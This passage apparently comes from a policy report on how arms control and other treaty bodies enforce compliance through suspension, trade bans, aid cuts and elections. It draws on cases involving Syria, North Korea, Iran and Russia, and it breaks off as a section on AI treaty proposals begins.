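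Russia and others called Syria's suspension political too, but the OPCW had followed the steps in its treaty. Investigators published their evidence, Syria had 90 days to respond, and the sponsors won the necessary two-thirds majority. Members skipped all of these steps in the South African and Israeli credentials votes.

The same manoeuvre is harder at the OPCW because a bare majority cannot declare a disputed question procedural, so opponents of a credentials challenge could probably force a two-thirds vote. A new treaty could remove the remaining doubt by limiting credentials checks to whether a delegation represents its government, and by making the suspension clause the only way to take away a member's right to participate for non-compliance.

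## Exclusion from technical cooperation and trade

Treaty bodies use exclusion against members that break the rules and against states that never joined. The members withhold something the excluded state wants, such as technical aid, supplies or trade. The state can lose money as well as influence, whereas losing its voting rights would only reduce its influence.

### Law without police

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that a legal system can enforce its rules without violence, by denying offenders "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They call this outcasting, and offer it as a reply to critics who often say that international law is not really law because no police force makes states obey it. The medieval Church outcast people by excommunicating them, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) does it by letting members restrict trade with a state that breaks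 its rules. International organisations usually rely on their member states, which control the trade and most of the money, to exclude offenders.

*Outcasting* (2011), a summary on the law blog Opinio Juris, stresses that outcasting goes further than shaming or shunning. A state that the OPCW merely condemns can keep buying chemicals, but if exporters refuse to sell to it, it loses supplies as well as reputation.

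The penalty for violating an arms control treaty has to come from another field, because nobody wants members to answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons. In a trade dispute, by contrast, the injured state can often answer a tariff with a tariff. Every member also has to be able to take part in the response, because a government that gasses its own citizens may not have injured any particular foreign state.

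Hathaway and Shapiro also ask whether members must take part in an exclusion or may choose to, and whether a designated body must rule on the breach first. They favour a ruling in most cases, because exclusion interrupts the cooperation it is meant to restore, and states that exclude each other too freely can bring down the whole system.

### Trade bans on states outside the treaty

Some exclusions apply without a ruling or a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules and restricts trade in them with every state that has not joined it. The rules differ by schedule.

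| Schedule | Example | Trade with states outside the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Banned since 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, except in some dilute products |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Exporter needs a certificate from the buyer's government that the use is peaceful |

The Schedule 2 ban gave chemical exporters a reason to want their governments to join the Convention. In 1997 the American chemical industry's trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The United States ratified the Convention that April, four days before it entered into force. The industry's support helped, although the Senate debate was mostly about security. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt has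 long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and a limit on chemical imports does little to change that kind of reasoning.

Automatic rules appeal to a body that wants to avoid a veto, because they take effect without a decision that a coalition could block. But they need a trigger that nobody can seriously dispute. Treaty membership works because a customs officer can look it up. Establishing that a country has dropped chlorine on a town takes evidence and judgement, so penalties for a breach nearly always require a vote.

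As a result, the chemical trade rules treated an honest state outside the Convention more harshly than a dishonest member. When Syria joined in 2013, it escaped the automatic ban on buying Schedule 2 chemicals, and it remained exempt while it concealed part of its arsenal. Exporters still could not knowingly help it make weapons, because the Convention forbids helping anyone do so. The conference did not address the disparity in the trade rules until 2023.

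### The IAEA's power to cut assistance

The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. If a state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute allows the Board to direct the "curtailment or suspension" of this help and of assistance from individual members. The Board can also call for the return of materials and equipment, but the Statute gives it no means of collecting them.

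These powers looked stronger in 1956, when the founders expected the agency to become an important supplier of nuclear material. The Statute has long provisions on how members would hand over uranium and how the agency would store and guard it. A country that ran its reactors on the agency's fuel would have had good reason to fear a recall. But states mostly bought reactors and fuel from each other, so the agency ended up with a modest aid programme and little to take back.

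### North Korea in 1994

On 10 June 1994 the IAEA Board suspended all assistance to North Korea except medical aid, after the country had refused inspections and unloaded its reactor without the agency's checks. The Moscow Times' *IAEA Set to Penalize North Korea* reported the day before the vote that 18 of the Board's 35 members had sponsored the draft. With that bare majority, the resolution could hardly fail. Whitaker (1994) reported in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea* that China opposed a UN embargo but did not vote in North Korea's favour in Vienna. The Board could therefore penalise North Korea while diplomats in New York still expected several weeks of bargaining over sanctions.

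The assistance was worth about a quarter of a million dollars a year, according to an IAEA source quoted by The Moscow Times, so the penalty was very small. Whitaker gave estimates that Koreans living in Japan sent North Korea between $400 million and $1 billion a year, at least 1,600 times as much, and the Board had no control over that money.

North Korea left the IAEA three days later. In its diplomatic note, included in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), it cited the Board's "sanctions" as a reason and said they had jeopardised its supreme interests. Losing a quarter of a million dollars in assistance can hardly have done that. North Korea was probably objecting to the public rebuke, or looking for an excuse to end inspections it already disliked. Either way, the Board could no longer use this penalty, because a state outside the agency has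 no assistance to lose.

In the end, North Korea let the inspectors stay at its main nuclear site after former US president Jimmy Carter met its leader that month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). It still kept them out of two fuel plants in July, but opened both in September, and its officials cited progress in talks with the United States. They made access to a new line at the reprocessing plant depend on the same talks.

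The United States had more to offer than the IAEA. In October 1994 it promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted eight years, although North Korea secretly began work on enrichment during that time. The United States and its partners stopped the oil in late 2002, but this did not bring North Korea back into compliance. North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks and then announced that it was leaving the NPT.

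### Iran in 2007

The Board cut the agency's assistance to Iran in March 2007 on the Security Council's orders. Resolution 1737 of December 2006 limited technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety, other humanitarian purposes and certain work on light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr. The secretariat then checked every current project in which Iran took part or could take part. The table gives its conclusions, from the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007).

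| Conclusion | National projects | Regional projects | Interregional projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
| Allow only activities that pass individual screening | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 34 | 6 | 55 |

UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) counted 22 suspended aid projects in Iran, only ten of which stopped completely. Iran kept its help with cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease and groundwater around Tehran. It lost help with planning future nuclear power plants, setting up a nuclear technology centre and using radiation to treat cables.

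The Board adopted the cuts by consensus, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007), even though developing countries worried that the precedent could threaten their own projects. The secretariat's recommendation persuaded them. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that the projects had nothing to do with enrichment and that enrichment would continue as planned, which it did.

The Council had thus decided which kinds of aid Iran could keep. The United Nations recorded that the Council's sanctions committee also received the agency's report on the cuts. The Board could have acted alone by a simple majority, because it had already found Iran in non-compliance and Iran had not corrected the breach. By waiting for the Council, the Board gained consensus but gave up a chance to show that it could impose the penalty on its own.

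In November 2006, a month before Security Council Resolution 1737, the IAEA rejected Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. The agency has to approve each project before assistance begins, so it could refuse this one without suspending any existing aid. Refusing a new benefit is politically easier than withdrawing an existing one and gives the target less to complain about.

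### The OPCW's trade measures against Syria

On 30 November 2023 the OPCW's conference recommended collective measures against Syria, the first time it had used Article XII.3 of the Convention. OPCW (2023) reports that 48 countries proposed the decision. It passed by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to the Daily Journal. Opponents would have needed 35 votes to block it. Only 36% of the members voted for it, 18 fewer countries than in the April 2021 vote on Syria's rights, which imposed a milder penalty.

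The OPCW conference first decided that Syria's conduct had caused the required "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the Convention. Its decision then recommends that members prevent the sale or transfer to Syria of listed chemical precursors and of equipment that can make either weapons or ordinary products. The recommendation covers goods in transit, sales by a member's nationals and deliveries on its ships or aircraft. The conference took the list of goods from the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea. The decision also recommends that members restrict other transfers that could help Syria make or deliver chemical weapons.

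These are recommendations, and members carry them out "in accordance with national laws". The OPCW has no customs service, so each government has to decide whether to change its export rules, find out what its companies are selling and prosecute those that break the ban. A government that voted against the decision can ignore it without breaching the Convention, as long as it does not help Syria make weapons. The United States and the European Union already had much wider sanctions on Syria, so the measures could only make a difference in countries that had no such sanctions.

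Voluntary measures can have some effect. In 1963 the Security Council asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa, and it made the embargo compulsory only in 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro note that several countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, stopped sales during the voluntary phase, but they consider compulsory sanctions more effective overall. Exclusion also costs the countries that impose it, and when it is voluntary, they lose sales to competitors that keep trading.

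The conference tried to deal with this by asking the director-general to report every year on transfers to Syria of the chemicals in the three schedules. A supplier that ignored the recommendation would at least risk exposure. The same paragraph also applies to other states, though this has attracted little notice. If the OPCW identifies another state party as responsible for a chemical attack in future, the director-general must report to the Executive Council on transfers to that state as well, with no further vote needed. An attribution would therefore draw attention to the state's suppliers, although it would not stop them from supplying it.

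No clear evidence shows that the measures changed Syria's behaviour. Assad's government fell a year later for unrelated reasons. The measures were also poorly matched to the attacks. Four of the six attacks that the OPCW's team has attributed to Syria involved chlorine, which is not in any of the schedules because it is so widely used in water treatment and industry.

The decision has no expiry date and, unlike the 2021 suspension, sets no conditions for ending the measures. The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, which AP (2026) described as a reward for "constructive engagement", but this would not by itself have cancelled the trade recommendation.

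### Firmer tools outside arms control

Three systems in other fields have gone further. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates trade in wild animals and plants. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, checks that companies in the European Union (EU) do not divert civilian nuclear material.

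| System | Trigger | Who decides | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES | Missing reports, inadequate laws or failure to protect a species | Standing Committee, a small group of member states | Recommendation that all members stop trade in listed species |
| Montreal Protocol, non-parties | A state has not joined | Nobody: the ban is automatic | Ban on trade in controlled substances |
| Montreal Protocol, members | A state exceeds its limits | Meeting of all parties, advised by a committee of ten | Suspension of rights, including trade |
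| Euratom | A company breaks safeguards rules | European Commission, the EU's executive | Withdrawal of nuclear material |

Mexico responded quickly to a CITES trade suspension in 2023. Illegal nets in the Gulf of California were drowning vaquitas, a porpoise species with only about ten animals left. In November 2022 the CITES Standing Committee told Mexico to produce an adequate protection plan and authorised the secretariat to act if Mexico did not. On 27 March 2023 the secretariat judged the plan inadequate and told members to stop commercial trade with Mexico in all CITES species, which include mahogany and crocodiles. Mexico sent a better plan, and the suspension ended after 17 days.

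The suspension was formally only a recommendation, like the OPCW's measures against Syria. It worked much faster because international trade in these species already requires permits, so other governments could stop accepting Mexican permits without new laws or a new inspection service. The Standing Committee had also decided in advance what would happen if Mexico fell short. But Mexico only had to submit a plan to get its trade back, so members gave up their main source of pressure before they could see whether Mexico would carry out the plan and remove nets from the water.

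The Montreal Protocol allows parties to trade the substances it controls only with other parties, and a member that breaks its limits can lose this privilege. Hathaway and Shapiro treat this as one of the most demanding forms of outcasting, because once the parties suspend a member, every party must stop trading these substances with it. The ban on trade with non-parties is one of the usual explanations for why South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992. Every UN member has since joined, so the ban now has no obvious country to apply to.

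The parties to the Montreal Protocol have relied more on help than on punishment when members fail to comply. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Over Russia's objection, the parties limited its exports of these substances largely to other former Soviet states and tied international funding to progress. Donors eventually paid about $19 million towards closing the Russian plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Because the export restriction and the funding coincided, their effects are hard to separate. Russia also had much less to lose by giving up refrigerant gases than a government does by giving up a weapon it thinks it needs.

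Unlike the IAEA and the OPCW, Euratom can penalise a company directly. Under Article 83 of its founding treaty, the European Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, that had sent nuclear material to the United States without declaring it under administration for four months. The company challenged the decision, and the European Court of Justice upheld it in 1993.

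The Commission can penalise a company more easily than a state, because a company cannot leave the treaty and national authorities enforce the decision if it resists. Euratom also formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use in its member states, so unlike the IAEA, it has a legal basis for threatening to take material away. But the member states accepted all this as part of a much closer political union. They also exempted material for defence, so the Commission never had authority over France's nuclear weapons programme. If a state is at fault, the Commission has to take it to court.

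### When exclusion bites

A government will give way only if it expects to lose more from exclusion than it gains from the breach. It must therefore value the withheld benefit and be unable to find a replacement it can afford, and the treaty's members must control the supply.

Withdrawing the IAEA's assistance to North Korea failed because the assistance was worth so little. Hathaway and Shapiro describe a similar problem with Burma, which was so isolated by 2011 that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. The measures against Syria failed the control condition because no member had to apply them, and the replacement condition because chlorine was easy to get. Mexico's wildlife trade met all three conditions. Almost every potential buyer belonged to CITES, and mahogany exporters could not quickly find customers elsewhere. Mexico also had to do relatively little to comply.

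Members that exclude another state must also be able to bear the cost of doing so. After a dispute over online gambling, a WTO arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year towards the United States. Antigua had not suspended any by 2011. 58% of its imports came from the United States, and Hathaway and Shapiro think it had far more to lose than to gain from suspending them.

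Treaty negotiators can make exclusion more likely to work by creating a benefit that only members receive, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade and the IAEA's founders tried to do with uranium. They can also require permits for the relevant trade from the start, so that members can stop it without having to create new controls during a crisis. Both steps are much easier before anyone knows which state will face exclusion.

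Withdrawing aid is least effective against a state that does not need it. The IAEA cut off technical assistance to Israel in 1981, after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, but this had no visible effect on Israeli policy. Israel already had an advanced nuclear programme and could do without the agency's help.

Such a state may still be vulnerable, as India was. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls but is not a treaty body. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to countries that, like India, did not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. India built its own reactors anyway, and in 1998 it tested more weapons. But it had too little domestic uranium, and by 2007 fuel shortages had cut its power reactors' output to roughly half of capacity.

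In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India after the United States pressed hard for one. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards, but it kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors outside the arrangement. Washington wanted a closer partnership with India and might have settled for less, so the embargo alone cannot explain the outcome. The offer to lift the embargo did bring inspectors into most of India's power reactors, though more than thirty years of exclusion had not stopped its weapons programme.

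## Whether consequences without force can restrain powerful states

Losing a vote, a seat or some trade may matter to a government that depends on its good standing abroad. It is less clear that such penalties can restrain a state with a large army, nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. The best-known argument for doubting it dates from 1961, when the IAEA was four years old and the OPCW did not yet exist.

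### The sceptical argument

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?". Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect violations. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought detection was only half the problem. He wrote that a government will cheat even if it expects inspectors to notice, provided it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

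Against a treaty body that works without the Security Council, the argument runs as follows:

1. Detection deters a state only if it expects a penalty that outweighs its gain.
2. Only force or broad economic sanctions can hurt a state that much.
3. Only the Security Council can oblige all states to take part in such measures.
4. A treaty body that acts without the Council can therefore deliver verdicts, but the verdicts have no effect.

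Iklé argued for the claim about deterrence. He was thinking mainly of how the injured country would react, and Roberts notes that Iklé hardly anticipated the Security Council's role. So one can accept his argument and still reject the conclusion about treaty bodies.

### How large a penalty has to be

A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had listed four possible consequences of a detected violation: world opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically, rearm to restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, or go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget violations. He thought economic sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect other policies.

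Iklé wanted responses to violations to do more than restore the earlier balance. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody notices, and others detect the violation with probability p. If they only restore the earlier balance, a violator they catch gains nothing, so its expected gain is (1 − p)G, which is above zero unless detection is certain. Iklé put the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". An additional penalty L deters the violator only if pL is greater than (1 − p)G. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must exceed the gain. If it is 90%, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain is enough.

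Better inspection therefore reduces the penalty that a treaty body needs. But this calculation assumes that detection removes the gain. A secret missile loses much of its value once rivals know about it and build their own, whereas an army that has used gas to capture a town keeps the town. In the second case the violator has G even if it is caught, so the penalty must exceed G/p. If the chance of detection is 90%, that is about 1.1 times the gain, which is ten times the penalty needed to deter a secret weapon of the same value. Mild consequences are thus much better suited to hidden programmes than to the open use of a banned weapon.

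### Breaches that call for help and breaches that call for punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states rarely flout a treaty on purpose. Breaches more often occur because the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the required changes take years. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Penalties would not have produced the missing data, since most of the other members, an expert group found, were developing countries that could not collect it without technical help.

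Political scientists call this view the managerial school, because it treats a breach as a problem for the members to solve together through negotiation, advice and money. Its supporters regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Chayes and Chayes start from the working assumption that states generally comply, but they admit that nobody can prove it. They ask how one would count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

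Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but think it proves little. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to sign treaties that require little of them. The three authors measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. SALT II, the US-Soviet nuclear agreement of 1979, was shallow by this measure because it allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

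In one model of why agreements need punishment, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the same pattern is plausible for arms.

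Both ambiguity and deliberate cheating led to breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The treaty let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both came out at about 36,000. American officials defended the excess under a clause on protection against air and submarine attack, so ambiguity explains at least part of it. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, which ambiguity does not explain. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Technical advice would not have prevented this, because Japan knew how heavy its ships were.

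Syria has needed both approaches at different times. The enforcement school better explains the deliberate concealment under Assad, but the government that replaced his needed help more than punishment. Inspectors can often tell the two situations apart by whether the state opens its sites.

Powerful states can rarely blame a breach on a lack of money or expertise. They do exploit ambiguous treaty terms, and a treaty body can limit this by settling disputed meanings early. But their serious breaches are more likely to be deliberate, so Iklé's claim about deterrence largely holds for such breaches.

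### Whether only force or broad sanctions can work

According to Downs and colleagues, a penalty has to outweigh what the violator gains, not the harm the violation does to others. Where the gain is small, a small penalty can be enough, without force or broad sanctions.

The Soviet Union once corrected a clear treaty breach without facing force or new broad sanctions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. It claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. Chayes and Chayes report that the United States raised the matter for years, sometimes at the highest level, and made progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving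 it. The Soviet Union finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

The managerial school can cite the long negotiations as evidence, and the enforcement school can cite the agreements that Washington held back. Mikhail Gorbachev's desire for better relations with the West also helped produce the outcome. He valued those relations more than the radar, but he might not have valued them more than a weapon that his generals thought essential. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that states kept some US-Soviet agreements partly because they expected punishment for a dramatic breach, although the texts had no formal enforcement provisions.

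Force and broad sanctions also have a poor record. In a 2001 review of forty years of arms control, Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime. Iraq had by then spent a decade under Council sanctions. The Council's penalties often fail against determined governments, so it would be unfair to dismiss a treaty body's penalties for failing against them too. The Council also cannot impose penalties on its own permanent members.

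### Whether every state has to take part

Only the Security Council can bind all states to impose sanctions, but Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralised, without perfectly coordinated action by every treaty member. A state that sells most of its exports to a few countries has reason to fear their sanctions even if no other country joins them. According to Chayes and Chayes, American pressure in the 1970s ended plans for plants in South Korea and Taiwan that could have separated plutonium. Both depended on the United States for their security, so it did not need a Council resolution. A state that does not depend so heavily on another country is much harder to influence.

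Powerful states have sometimes accepted penalties that they could not veto. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling or the retaliation that followed, and members authorised retaliation only once. Since the WTO was founded in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Downs and colleagues treat this change as evidence that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The United States accepted the change because it expected to win cases as well as lose them.

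The United States later found another way to block rulings. Appointments to the WTO's appeal body require consensus, and the United States refused to approve new judges until the body stopped working in December 2019. A government that lost a case could then prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not hear the appeal. If a treaty removes the veto over penalties but keeps one over appointments, a state may therefore still be able to block penalties.

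### Russia's defeats at the OPCW

Russia's case directly tests what a treaty body can do to a permanent member of the Security Council. Russia had sat on the OPCW's governing board, the Executive Council, since the organisation began. In November 2023 it came last of four Eastern European states competing for three seats, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It received 65 votes, one fewer than the required minimum, though one more would at best have tied it with the weakest winner. Its vote total has fallen at every election since.

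| Election | Votes for Russia | Winning rivals |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 65 | Poland (123), Lithuania, Ukraine |
| November 2024 | 56 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) |
| November 2025 | 51 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107) |
| November 2026 | 46 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) |

The Russian state news agency TASS reported the 2026 count, and its earlier reports, including *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, give Russia's other totals. Poland's 2023 figure comes from the Polish government's *Poland in the OPCW Executive Council* (2023).

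Russia says the elections are unfair. According to China Daily, its foreign ministry blamed Western pressure for the 2023 result and said Russia was entitled to the seat because it has the largest chemical industry in the region. After the 2026 vote, its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the conference that a group of states bound by "bloc discipline" could change the Convention's provisions as it wished. According to TASS, he also complained that the voting formula had forced Russia and its supporters to vote for their direct rivals.

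Russia's best argument is about industry. One of Eastern Europe's seats goes "as a rule" to a state with a large chemical industry, and that is hard to call a rule if members set it aside four times running. But the phrase allows exceptions, and the Convention also gives states a right to serve on the Council by rotation. Russia had held one of the region's five seats for 26 years, and the region has 23 states.

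Tarabrin's complaint about the formula appears accurate, but the formula did not decide the result. The three candidates in 2026 received 274 votes, the total from 137 ballots with two names each. If every ballot named two candidates, Russia's 46 supporters also cast 46 votes for Poland or Estonia. Without those votes, each rival would still have had 91, about twice Russia's total. The same calculation with the 2024 totals reported by TASS gives North Macedonia a 79 to 56 win over Russia.

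Pressure is harder to rule out. The 2023 ballot was secret (FDD, 2024), so a government could have promised its vote to the West and then voted for Russia. Secrecy makes pressure less effective, but it does not show that there was none. Tarabrin also objected that countries with shared military and political interests would hold more than a third of the Executive Council. His concern is reasonable because that share is enough to block a substantive decision, though not to pass one.

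The main reply came from Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, who wrote after the 2026 vote that a state that systematically violates the Convention "cannot oversee its implementation", according to Interfax-Ukraine. In *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected to the Executive*, Lithuania's foreign ministry similarly interpreted the first defeat as a judgement on Russia's aggression against another state party and its violations of the Convention.

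Members may vote for whomever they like without giving reasons. An election is therefore easy to use against a powerful state, because nobody has to prove a breach, but it is a poor penalty for the same reason. When the conference suspended Syria's rights, it told Syria how to regain them, whereas nobody has told Russia how to win back its seat. Russia can also dismiss the result as politics because no treaty organ has found it in breach.

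### What the defeats achieved

Russia has had no vote in the Executive Council since its last term ended in May 2024, so it cannot vote there on reports about its own conduct or delay decisions that other members want to take by consensus. Its absence also helps supporters of contested decisions reach the two-thirds threshold, because Russia would have voted no and the state now in its seat might vote yes.

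Russia remains a full member of the OPCW and can still vote in its conference. At the session that removed it from the Executive Council, Russia sat on the ten-member committee that checks delegates' credentials and voted against the trade measures on Syria, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2023). FDD reports that Russia and its partners also forced votes on two decisions at that session, including one on the budget.

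There is no evidence that losing the seat changed Russia's conduct. Ukraine kept accusing Russia of chemical attacks through all four elections, although the OPCW has not attributed any to Russia. FDD (2023) called the first defeat positive but inadequate progress towards holding Russia accountable. Russia clearly places some value on the seat, because it has tried to regain it every year. But it has not been willing to give up its war to get the seat back, and a government that has staked so much on winning is unlikely to do so for a seat in any international organisation.

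Exclusion may also harm the other members. Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, said that Russia's absence would significantly weaken the Convention, according to TASS's *Russia's absence from OPCW Executive Council weakens Convention*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a government with no part in decisions does have less reason to defend or fund them, and Russia had been withholding some of its dues even while it held its Council seat.

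### When the target leaves

A state can escape many penalties by leaving the treaty. Chayes and Chayes point out that US-Soviet arms agreements had much the same withdrawal clause as the Chemical Weapons Convention. North Korea left the IAEA three days after the agency's Board cut the country's assistance. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted a report that condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against the report, announced the following month that it was leaving the League, and kept Manchuria until 1945.

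The right to withdraw from a treaty limits the penalties a treaty body can impose, unless those penalties still apply after a state leaves. Members can raise this limit by making membership more valuable, or by agreeing in advance on measures against a state that leaves while in breach. A state that withdraws remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but its withdrawal usually ends the inspections that would reveal new ones.

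Injured states sometimes withdraw from treaties too. For years, the United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had no governing board or neutral inspectorate. The United States withdrew in August 2019. This freed it to build such missiles itself, roughly the restoration that Iklé described, but also ended Russia's legal obligation to limit its own.

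Russia and Syria both stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after Syria lost its voting rights and Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council. Leaving would strongly suggest that a state wants chemical weapons, so even an isolated government may prefer to stay and deny any violations. This gives the OPCW some room to act, though two cases do not show how a great power would respond to a penalty that cost it a lot of money.

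### When other states use force

The other danger is that states lose patience and attack the suspected violator. Roberts, writing two years before the American invasion of Iraq, considered unilateral American strikes on illegal weapons programmes. He thought they might reassure allies and discourage other governments from cheating, but would also increase resistance in Moscow and Beijing, anger American allies and make it harder to build coalitions against the next violator.

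Force can also damage the treaty body. The strikes that followed the IAEA Board's June 2025 finding against Iran drove out the agency's inspectors. The finding neither authorised the attack nor made it lawful. But if governments come to expect bombing after such a finding, hesitant board members have a reason to vote against making one, and suspected states have a reason to tell inspectors less about where their nuclear material is.

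Force does not restrain powerful states, because no government is likely to bomb Russia, China or the United States over a treaty violation when each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Readiness to use force therefore makes enforcement more unequal, since it threatens only the states that others dare to punish.

### Countermeasures and coalition sanctions

International law gives states some ways to respond to a violation short of war. They can always take unfriendly but legal steps, such as expelling diplomats, ending aid or refusing to sell weapons. They can also take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's breach. Freezing that state's property even though a treaty forbids it might qualify. The law of treaties separately lets states suspend all or part of an agreement if another party seriously breaches it.

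The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to stop, give notice and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury and aim to bring the violator back into compliance. They must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, should be reversible where possible, and must end when the violator complies. A state that acts on a mistaken accusation is itself in breach, so relying only on its own judgement is a legal risk.

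The rules on countermeasures are less clear for states that the breach did not injure directly. Every party has a legal interest in a ban on chemical weapons, but the International Law Commission left open whether they may all take countermeasures against a violator. In practice, many governments act anyway. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without a Council decision. This was a far heavier penalty than either the OPCW or the IAEA can impose, but Russia continued the war. A coalition can get around the veto to impose heavy penalties, but these do not guarantee compliance either.

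Coalitions also tend to punish selectively, because governments are slower to act against a friend or an important trading partner than against a rival. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States found little or no support for economic penalties, according to Roberts. He also notes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes's objection that only major powers can impose sanctions alone, which makes the legitimacy of such sanctions "deeply suspect".

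A treaty body can reduce this problem by deciding, before anyone responds, whether a state broke the treaty, so that other states need not rely on one government's evidence. Roberts writes that many American allies stopped trusting US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove its claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia.

Members could agree in advance which measures would follow a finding of noncompliance, whichever state it concerned. They could not force a government to apply those measures to its own ally. But to spare the ally, that government would have to break a public promise, whereas under the present rules it only has to do nothing.

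## How AI treaty proposals arrange verification and consequences

No treaty body for artificial intelligence exists yet, and no international inspector checks what companies train in their data centres. Existing arms control bodies cannot easily take this on. In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design, but it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its safety tests for review (Tech Policy Press, *The world has arms control regimes*). Researchers have drafted treaties that would create a new body, and two of the drafts are detailed enough to show who would vote, inspect and punish.

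### Official talks since September 2026

Governments have agreed on much less than these treaty proposals call for. In September 2026 Donald Trump and a group of technology executives signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The same month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

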